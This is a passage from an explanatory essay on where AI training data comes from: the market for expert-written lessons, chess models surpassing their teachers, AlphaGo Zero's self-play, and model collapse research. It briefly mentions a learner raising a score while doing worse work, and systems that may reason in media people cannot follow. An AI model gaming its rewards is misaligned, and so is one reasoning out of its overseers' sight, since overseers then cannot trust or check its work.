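A fivefold gain would cover less than two years of growth at 2.4 times a year, because methods like these multiply the value of the stock only once, while demand has multiplied every year. Developers could also make their models larger while training them on the same amount of text, which Epoch AI estimates would be worth up to about a hundredfold increase in computing before progress levelled off. Paying people to write additional general text is much less promising. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would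 produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What public text leaves out

Much writing is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Even if developers could use all of it, they would gain only about a year and a half before running out of text. In practice they would gain less, because most of the writers never agreed to this, the text is split among competing companies, and its quality is probably lower than that of ordinary web pages.

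People also know things they have never written down. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person can use but can't fully put into words, such as an electrician's feel for when a screw is tight enough. Even when people could explain their reasoning, they often write down only the result. A signed contract contains the clauses a lawyer chose, but usually not the ones she rejected or her reasons for rejecting them. A model trained on a million contracts has to infer those reasons, and it may get them wrong when a client's situation is unusual.

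Recordings of office work fill in some of the missing steps. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes a trade in these recordings. People in the industry told Huxiu's reporters that a record of what a user did in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420). A record of a complete work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan. The founder of one profitable app asked a friend at the AI developer DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend advised him to give up on products and sell data.

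Developers can also build a place where a model practises the work itself. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to train AI systems, bought Deeptune this year for that purpose. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. He argues that no model inherently knows how a task gets done, or how a specific company does it according to its own systems, policies and standards. General knowledge of a task may be common to a whole profession, but each firm has its own way of doing it, which changes whenever the firm changes its rules. A model can practise by trial and error in a copy of an accounting program, but someone still has to explain which invoices the finance director wants to see.

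Physical work is harder to capture. Epoch estimates that the web holds 1,350 trillion tokens of video, which is about 1.4 million years of footage at about 30 tokens a second. But probably little of it clearly shows someone's hands at work. Even good footage of a plumber shows where he puts the wrench but not how hard he pulls it. Sensors in a tool or glove could measure the force, so some tacit skill is missing from the record only because nobody has measured it. Mercor's website now lists robotics among the company's services.

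A more speculative proposal is to record brain activity. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because all voluntary actions originate in the brain, they reveal only part of what happens when a person thinks, and brain scans might reveal some of the rest. Since such data is scarce, he suggests saving it for the steps where it would help most. One method would add brain signals to training on human ratings, and another would use the signals to guide a model's step-by-step reasoning.

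The argument shows that there is more to record, but little of the extra information in a scan might be useful. Donoso, who works for the neurotechnology company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, acknowledges that current brain data is also expensive and inconsistent, and he has no trained general-purpose model to offer as evidence. Recordings would have to work better than asking the lawyer why she rejected the clause.

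### Paying experts to explain themselves

Developers now ask people for their knowledge on a large scale. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) about people who train AI systems after losing work to them, describes how this training has changed. Workers used to write sample answers and rate the chatbot's answers. Models trained on such ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers wanted similar tests for other kinds of work, so they have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement.

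One of these workers, whom the report calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. She opened an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but it led to an interview with an AI system, which looked so suspicious that she closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor. This time she took the interview, and later joined several hundred people on one of the company's projects. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote ideal answers and listed everything that made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

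A model can do more with an hour of an expert's time when the expert writes a list of scoring criteria instead of an ideal answer. An ideal answer teaches the model how to handle one question, while criteria let it try the question many times and get a score for each attempt, even attempts that look nothing like the expert's answer. But the model also learns to satisfy whatever the expert wrote down, including the mistakes. Even tests for code can be faulty. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI stopped using a well-known programming benchmark after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked.

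Mathematicians teach models more directly. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the essayist circe describes a friend's work on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He gives a model a problem and its final answer, and the model tries to reconstruct the reasoning. He corrects the first wrong line, and the model continues from there. It usually takes up to three or four corrections to reach a sound argument. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. He earns nothing for a problem of his own that the model solves quickly, so the platform pays for his problems only when they require something the model can't yet do.

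Mercor is one of the largest companies in this market. On 10 November 2026 Foody announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. He wrote that the company had more than five million experts in its network and that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. But 凤凰网 reports that, by Mercor's own count, only about 30,000 professionals, or 0.6% of that network, work on the platform each week.

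Mercor profits if customers believe that demand compounds, but there is also outside evidence of growth. The news site Bianet reports that Mercor's gross revenue was running at about $2 billion a year in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. (Gross revenue normally includes what the company pays its experts.) According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the company plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win business from Chinese developers.

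Those developers have become more careful buyers, however. 虎嗅 reports that model makers are tightening their purchases, calculating the return on their spending and blacklisting suppliers whose data is messy. On one project that Bianet describes, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the number of workers tripled. One of those workers went from 20 paid hours a week to three in her last two weeks. Another trainer, on a team of 30 at the Russian company Yandex, learned by email that a two-year project had ended.

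None of this proves that developers are spending less on experts overall. A client that triples its workforce may be spending more in total while paying less for each answer, and a client may cancel a project because the data was bad or because it already had enough. But some of the work is being automated. The Kimi Team used a large automated process to generate examples of a model using tools, and 虎嗅 mentions unconfirmed reports that suppliers pay experts to put their names to machine-made data. If those reports are true, sales of "expert" data overstate how much experts are teaching.

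### What the price of a lesson reveals

The price of a lesson is evidence of the marginal value of data, which is how much the next piece would improve a system today. Suppose a developer already has 10,000 worked tax cases, and one more would improve its model enough to bring in $500. The developer will pay up to $500 for that case, or less if several accountants are competing to supply it. You can't tell from the price what the first 10,000 cases were worth, or how many useful ones are left.

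A rising price could also have more than one cause. Models may have become better at turning expert advice into profitable work, which is Foody's explanation. Or developers may already have bought the easy lessons, leaving only those that few specialists can give. For example, the mathematician on Outlier has to look harder for a problem each time the model improves. If platforms raised his pay for the extra searching, their revenue per useful problem would go up because good problems were running out.

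Total spending has a similar weakness, because it can grow even as demand for each particular lesson ends. Once a tax adviser has written good criteria for a common kind of return, the developer can copy them at almost no cost and has little reason to commission them again. It may hire a surgeon next, and then a tax adviser in another country. Spending could grow for years as developers move through the professions, so an individual tax adviser could learn little from that growth about her own prospects. New tax laws would bring some of the work back.

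Mercor's valuation reflects investors' forecast of the future profits of just one company. Mercor also sells evaluation and training services to other businesses. A competitor could ruin its profits even if experts were still indispensable, and it could prosper by selling software after most of its experts had left.

Developers can get better evidence by comparing the same model trained with and without a batch of expert data. 虎嗅 reports that some buyers have begun to do this. If developers repeated the test as models improved, using batches of similar quality from the same profession, they could see whether accountants or surgeons were running out of things to teach. If the benefit fell, the model might have learned nearly everything in the batch, or the training method might be failing to extract the rest.

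## Can a system that learned from people surpass them?

A model can be better than the people it learned from even if it only imitates them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They selected weaker players' games from about a billion played on Lichess in 2023, and trained small language models to predict each game character by character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. They gave neither model a board, the rules or any indication of which players were stronger.

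The researchers then had each model play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. Both models played at around a 1500 level. On this kind of scale, a lead of 450 points means an expected score of more than 90%, so the first model should easily have beaten the players it had imitated. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

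The result depends on how the program picks its moves. The model gives a probability for each possible continuation, and a setting called *temperature*, written $\tau$, determines how strongly the program favours the likeliest ones. In the usual form, it chooses a move of probability $p_i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}} .$$

Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At temperature 1, the program picks them at those rates. At 0.5 it picks the first move 66% of the time, and at 0.1 over 99% of the time.

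The chess models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1 a perfect imitator can't be better than the best player in its data, provided that every player is equally likely to have supplied the example for any given position. Such an imitator in effect picks a player at random for each move, so its average result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a temperature close to zero, the imitator always plays the most popular move instead, as if the players had voted.

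### When a vote beats the voters

Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68 .$$

If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and form their opinions independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all took their opinions from the same newspaper, the majority would be right no more often than a single adviser.

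Even a partial overlap in the advisers' errors limits how accurate the majority can be. Suppose a popular misconception makes every adviser wrong on 30% of questions, and on the rest they are independently right 86% of the time. Each is still right about 60% of the time overall. The majority will get nearly all the other questions right, but it can't do better than 70% overall, however many advisers join.

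Advisers can also complement each other. Imagine four chess specialists who each know the best move in a different quarter of all positions and otherwise choose at random among 20 legal moves. In any position, one of them plays the best move for certain and the other three each play it one time in 20. Its share of the vote is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{20}\right) \approx 0.29 ,$$

while every other move gets less than 4%. The most popular move is always the best one, though each specialist finds it only 29% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

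Real players' mistakes are less regular. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much a low temperature helped the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Its chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at different moments.

The researchers think the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of move than the groups with lower rating limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random errors. If so, the weaker players' games do not contain what the stronger ones know, and no vote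 among the weaker players could recover it. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the comparison had to leave out most middle-game positions, which occur just once.

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result. It shows that a model can remove its teachers' errors, but it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

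*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for an imitator to surpass its teachers. One is voting, which the paper calls *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question as the people who know most about it would. In *skill generalization*, it combines facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

To study these separately, the researchers built a web of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the experts' writings.

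In the voting experiment, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly after learning from 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, though at temperature 1 it was hardly better than the experts. Most experts didn't have to know the right answer, because their errors were all different. If 20 experts give the right answer and no more than a few of the other 80 make the same mistake, the right answer is still the most common.

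People outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it, however, so a vote may fail. An imitator can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can surpass both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0 .$$

Here $r_a$ is how well expert $a$ does on a given question, $g_a$ is the probability that a text on that question comes from $a$, and the average is over all test questions. On the whole, the expert who is better on a question should write more about it.

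Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about encryption, and a cryptographer does the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of both, each expert scores 60%. If each also writes 80% of the texts on his or her own subject, a model that copies them in those proportions will score

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\% .$$

The model will score 60% if both people write equally often about the two subjects, and 42% if each writes mostly about the other's subject. Selection doesn't require a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues proved that one is necessary, but their proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to write about any given subject.

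To test skill generalization, the researchers asked questions that took two steps to answer. For example, one expert might know which company a woman works for, and another might know which city the company is in. Neither could say which city she works in, but a model that has learned both facts could. It would have to treat "works for" and "is in" as relations that can be chained, which is simpler than memorising a separate answer for every possible pair.

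Skill generalization is the only one of these routes that leads to an answer no single teacher had. Even that answer follows from what people had already written down. If two chemists have each published half of an argument, a model may combine the halves, but it can't work out the result of a missing experiment this way unless the published results imply it.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

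DeepMind's first programs for the board game Go used a network that learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning, while a second network learned to forecast the winner. A version now known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and had no human games. It was the forerunner of AlphaZero, and both learn by adjusting a network to match the results of a search. The search is what allows the program to improve without a teacher. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 continuations. At every step of a simulation, it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

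$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)} .$$

$Q(a)$ is the average forecast from earlier simulations that included the move, $P(a)$ is the probability the network first gave it, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high $P(a)$ that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as $N(a)$ grows. If one of these moves keeps leading to bad positions, its $Q(a)$ falls and the search turns to other moves.

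The search therefore usually picks a stronger move than the network would by itself, and as the network learns to match those moves, it guides the search better. This is a kind of imitation, but the network imitates the program's own search, which improves as the network does. Search still made a large difference at the end of training. The final network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

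The program also needed to try moves outside its current style, so during training it mixed random noise into the network's suggestions. This made the search sometimes explore moves the network had rated poorly. A new version of the network replaced the old one only after winning more than 55% of 400 games against it, which guarded against changes that looked good by luck.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, much as a beginner does. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it played AlphaGo Lee under the same conditions as the match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, although it ran on four of Google's AI chips and its opponent ran on 48.

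During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Ladders, a type of long capturing sequence, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### Were the human games any use?

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server, to find out what human examples would have added. At first it played better than the self-taught network. It was also better at predicting human moves, giving the highest probability to the move the person made in 60% of positions. But the self-taught network beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

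The system that modeled human players more accurately therefore played worse. Learning from human games helped the network at first, but copying them more accurately wouldn't have improved its play much more, because the players made mistakes.

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The human games may not explain the gap, because Master also relied on features that people had designed by hand.

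The phrase "without human knowledge" also needs some qualification, because people defined the game and designed the learner, although they gave AlphaGo Zero no advice on how to play well. Silver and colleagues say they gave the program the exact rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move. They also built in a network suited to a square grid and the fact that a rotated board is equivalent to the original. They had to choose an unusual scoring system, because the rules people play by don't give a definite score if a game stops before the borders are settled.

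### Why Go was a favourable case

Because the rules of Go are exact, a program can calculate what will happen after any move without trying it in the real world. A program that advises a company on prices can't do this, because nobody has a complete set of rules for how customers will respond.

The result of a game of Go is also beyond dispute, whereas the score of a business letter would have to come from someone's opinion or a measurement such as sales. A learner might find a way to raise that score while writing worse letters.

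AlphaGo Zero could also practice extremely quickly. It played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, or about 19 a second. A professional who played two games a day would need some 6,700 years to play as many. Drug trials can't be sped up nearly that much, because patients take time to recover or fall ill.

Self-play also gives a system something to learn from the first game, because even two players who move at random will produce a winner. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner keeps winning about half its games and the task never becomes hopeless or trivial. Most work offers no such opponent, and games that require cooperating with people raise other difficulties.

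Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered closed problems with a precise score but did not go on to master open-ended ones. Systems trained on human text can handle a wider range of problems but, in their view, have largely lost the ability to discover things for themselves.

### The case for learning from experience

Their proposed "era of experience" is meant to recover that ability without losing the breadth. They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. New theorems and inventions aren't in that data, so the system needs a source of data that gets better as it does. A strong enough learner will outgrow any fixed recipe for generating synthetic data. The consequences of a system's own actions are a better source, because a more capable system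 can attempt harder things.

Such a system would learn continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot usually carries little over from one conversation to the next. It might operate a telescope or a laboratory robot. It would also build a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of its actions. In Silver and Sutton's example, a health assistant would use its world model to predict how recommending a gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct the model after observing the result.

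Silver and Sutton also expect systems that learn from results to stop reasoning the way people do. Today's language models often work through a problem in words, partly because developers trained them on human reasoning. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and they expect these systems to find better ones. They admit that this could make the systems harder for people to understand.

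The first premise, that useful data is nearly gone, is the weakest part of the argument. Silver and Sutton give no figures for how much is left, and Epoch's forecast and the continuing trade in expert lessons both suggest that it hasn't run out. But the argument could hold even if plenty remained, because an endless supply of text from people who don't know how to cure a disease might not contain the cure.

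Silver and Sutton also overstate their case when they write that systems trained on human data and feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The chess imitators played better than every player in their data, and a model that combines facts from two specialists can produce a conclusion that is new to both. The claim is much more plausible for discoveries that depend on new observations.

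Observation takes time, however. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug designed by an AI system would still need real-world trials, and they suggest that such delays may slow AI systems' self-improvement. A world model can reduce the number of trials, but only as far as its predictions are right, and checking them requires more observations.

It's also unclear how soon the methods will be ready. In 2025 Silver and Sutton called the transition imminent and said that today's technology was a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. Sutton was more cautious in *Experience beats knowledge*, a National University of Singapore news article, where he said that most existing algorithms still couldn't learn continually or learn how to learn, and that superintelligent agents would take several decades. The two statements are consistent if he thinks the transition will begin soon and take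 a long time. He also predicted that people would come to see large language models as a "momentary fixation".

Many people who build those models disagree. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still believe language models can go a long way. Part of the disagreement is about where to start, since a developer can train a model on human text first and then let it learn from experience.

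### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to train its system without human text. Its investor Sequoia Capital summarises the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." *Pre-training* is the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that learns everything, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, through its own experience in a world designed to teach it.

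Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round ever. Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II.

This is evidence that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously. But the team's best-known successes with this method were in games, and a superlearner would have to do something fundamentally different. To support Sequoia's description, the company would need to show that a single system had learned many unrelated skills without human examples and could use them outside the environment where it practised.

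Someone also has to build that practice world. If it is a simulation, engineers will write its physics, and the system will learn any errors in their equations. A system that "derives the laws of physics from first principles", as Sequoia imagines, would derive the laws its engineers had programmed unless it also had access to real instruments. Engineers would also have to choose rewards that make physics worth learning.

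Sequoia's list of things the superlearner might rediscover includes language, which is different from rediscovering physics. Anyone can find out how stones fall by dropping enough of them, but no experiment on stones will reveal that English speakers call them "stones". A group of AI systems might invent their own language, and it might suit their purposes better than English. To talk to people, they would still have to learn from human speech or writing, even if they knew more about the rest of the world than anyone alive.

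### Language models that learn from checked answers

Language models can also learn from experience after their pre-training. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers, without anyone having to write out the reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer quoted by Silver and Sutton, said of its own model that "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

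DeepMind's AlphaProof used a similar approach with formal mathematics. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Silver and Sutton, it proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. The result showed that the method could work outside board games, though a silver medal in a contest for school students doesn't put a program ahead of the best mathematicians.

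AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model both started from human material, and there is a good reason for this. Trial and error can only reinforce successes that occur at least occasionally. A program that types letters at random has a chance of about

$$26^{-10} \approx 7\times10^{-15}$$

of producing a given ten-letter word, and its chance of producing a valid proof is far smaller still. Every attempt would get a score of zero, and the program would have no way to tell which were closer to being right. Two random Go players don't have this problem, because one of them always wins. Pre-training on human text makes a language model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

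So if a language model surpasses people in a subject after such training, that doesn't show it could have done so without learning from them. But it may no longer need human examples in that subject, much as someone who has learned to read no longer needs a reading teacher.

The model will still need problems of the right difficulty. If it solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, all its attempts get the same score and it can't learn from comparing them. As the model improves, more of the old problems become too easy. People can write harder ones, but the model can also set its own. For example, it could write a short program, predict the output and run the program to check. It could write longer programs whenever its predictions became too accurate.

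This would restore some of what AlphaGo Zero got from always facing an equal opponent, but an opponent in Go also keeps the learner working on problems that matter for the game. A system that invents its own problems might drift into ones that are hard but pointless, such as predicting the output of extremely convoluted code. Similarly, the chess puzzle generator produced positions that earned a reward but that players would not enjoy. So even after people had stopped helping to solve problems, they might still be needed to say which ones are worth solving.

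### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning might teach a language model something new, or it might just make the model more reliable at what it could already do. To tell the difference, researchers can compare the model before and after training and allow each version many attempts. If a model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

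$$1 - (1 - p)^k .$$

Suppose a model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and a harder one on 1%. After training, it solves the easier problem on 90% of attempts but never solves the harder one, because the training reinforced a style of answer that works only on the easier problem. With one attempt at each, the trained version does far better. But given 500 attempts at each, the original has a 99.3% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, while the trained version still fails. In this example, training made the model more reliable on the easier problem but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

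If the trained model regularly solves a problem that the original failed on 10,000 times in a row, training probably added an ability rather than just making the model more consistent. Even so, 10,000 failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the original's success rate was below about 0.03%. A researcher could always argue that the original had the ability but very rarely used it.

Taken far enough, that argument would also apply to AlphaGo Zero. A player who picks legal moves at random could, by luck, make the same moves AlphaGo Zero made in any game it won, so one could describe all of AlphaGo Zero's training as making rare good games common. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the random player already knew how to play Go. It is more useful to ask how many attempts it would have taken to find the good answer without the training, and whether that many attempts would have been practical.

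In practice, a system can surpass people just by becoming more reliable. The chess imitators gained hundreds of rating points without further training by always playing the move they already rated most likely. A model that finds a particular proof once in a million attempts is useless to a mathematician who has to read them all. If training raises the rate to one in ten, she may get a proof she would never have found herself.

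## Would AI systems get worse without new human data?

Many commentators argue that AI will always need people because models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call *model collapse*. Chatbots are filling the web with text, a form of *synthetic data* (data that comes from a model instead of from people), and these commentators expect later models to train on it, each generation copying the mistakes of the one before. In Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, the mathematician Yasser Roudi imagines a hospital system that misreads brain scans as a result. According to Live Science, collapse has so far not happened to any AI system in use.

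### A bell curve that narrows

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, to the results. She then throws the measurements away, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, uses the sample's own average as the centre and the mean squared distance from it as the variance. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. The losses compound, and after $k$ rounds the expected variance is

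$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^k \sigma_0^2 .$$

This is about 37% of the original after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The centre also drifts, because nothing pulls it back to the true average. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. If the real heights had a standard deviation of 7 cm, the curve would describe people of fairly similar height, with an average that is wrong by 5 or 6 cm.

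Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the starting value. The average variance over many runs stays level only because a few runs grow very wide while most shrink.

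When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. If a word makes up one in every thousand, there is a $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ chance that a sample of 1,000 words will miss it. A model that only counts the words in a sample without it will give it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. A word that makes up 5% of the text is practically certain to survive the same round. Eventually only one word will be left, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original share of the text.

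### The experiment that started the debate

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the training text, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

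Later generations produced more and more text that the first model rated as likely, but also some sentences it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Perplexity on real text also rose, but not without limit. *Position*, an assessment of the research on collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), reports that in an earlier version of the experiment perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

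The models probably made the decline worse by searching for highly probable continuations, which left out unusual ones. Favoring probable moves with a low temperature helped the chess imitators surpass the players they imitated, because a player needs only one good move, but a model of English must also learn the sentences people rarely write.

In a second version, Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at each generation and found only minor degradation. They concluded that developers must preserve access to the original data and keep getting new data that language models did not write. Their experiment supports the first recommendation better than the second, because the articles they mixed in were old data.

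### What happens when nobody deletes the old data

The worst results come from setups in which each generation's data replaces everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with simply adding the new data to the old. They trained a series of small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, the error on real stories rose with each generation. When the researchers kept everything, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

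A model of drug molecule shapes behaved in much the same way over eight generations. A model of human faces did slightly worse. Keeping the old photographs greatly slowed its decline, but the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces it generated.

The researchers also worked out the errors for a simple case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data with random noise. If the first model's error is $E_1$, the error after $n$ rounds is

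$$E_n = n\,E_1 \ \text{ if each dataset replaces the last,}$$

$$E_n = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \ \text{ if all the data stays.}$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. In the second case, it never exceeds 1.65 times the original, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its noise adds less error.

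But the second case is also disappointing, because the developer now has 100 times as much data and a slightly worse model. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to less than a hundredth of $E_1$. Unchecked output adds no information that the model didn't already contain, so keeping the old data keeps the model from getting much worse but doesn't improve it.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so by their definition the model has avoided it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a study of models that learn from one another's output, instead defines collapse as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, which means the model has collapsed badly.

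### Can a little synthetic data do lasting harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't solve the problem. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In a simple regression setting with a very large amount of data, the synthetic part adds an error of roughly

$$\zeta \approx p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta ,$$

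where $p$ is the synthetic share and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real. This error remains however large the dataset becomes, as long as the share stays the same.

The effect is milder than its name suggests when the share of synthetic data is small. At a 1% share, $p^2$ is 0.0001, so the lasting error is a ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data of the same quality would cause. The model's error levels off slightly too high, but the model doesn't decay. At a 50% share, the effect is much larger, with a lasting error one quarter of that from purely synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, though the trend can reverse for extremely large ones.

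In practice, some synthetic text helps. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse in many subjects. The study covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen if the models' output were added back into the mixture many times.

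Collapse also takes longer with more samples. The fitted curve loses 63% of its variance in 100 rounds with 100 samples, but would need a million rounds with a million samples. Schaeffer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the web and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before anyone noticed the start of total collapse. That calculation covers only losses from random sampling. A network also makes errors in fitting its data, which more samples don't remove. These errors are presumably why OPT-125m was writing about jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

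Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline, since developers keep old data and filter what they add. Two of the four also worked on Gerstgrasser's study, which supports the same view. They do expect models to lose rare material, though they can't say how much. More recent evidence points the same way. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that a Llama model trained on its own accumulated answers to school mathematics problems improved at its strong skills but got worse at its weak ones, a decline that an average score could hide.

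### How little real data is enough?

In some simple models, one real example per round of training is enough to prevent collapse. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies a broad family of statistical models that includes the normal curve. With purely synthetic data, the averages that define the model drift randomly until it gets stuck producing only a few outputs. A real example pulls the model back towards the truth. This pull weakens as the dataset grows, but the random drift in each round shrinks at the same rate, so one example is still enough.

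If the researcher in the heights example adds one height from the real population to the 100 generated ones in every round, the model avoids total collapse but is still distorted. Its expected variance settles at about two thirds of the original instead of falling to zero. With ten real heights per round, it settles at about 95%.

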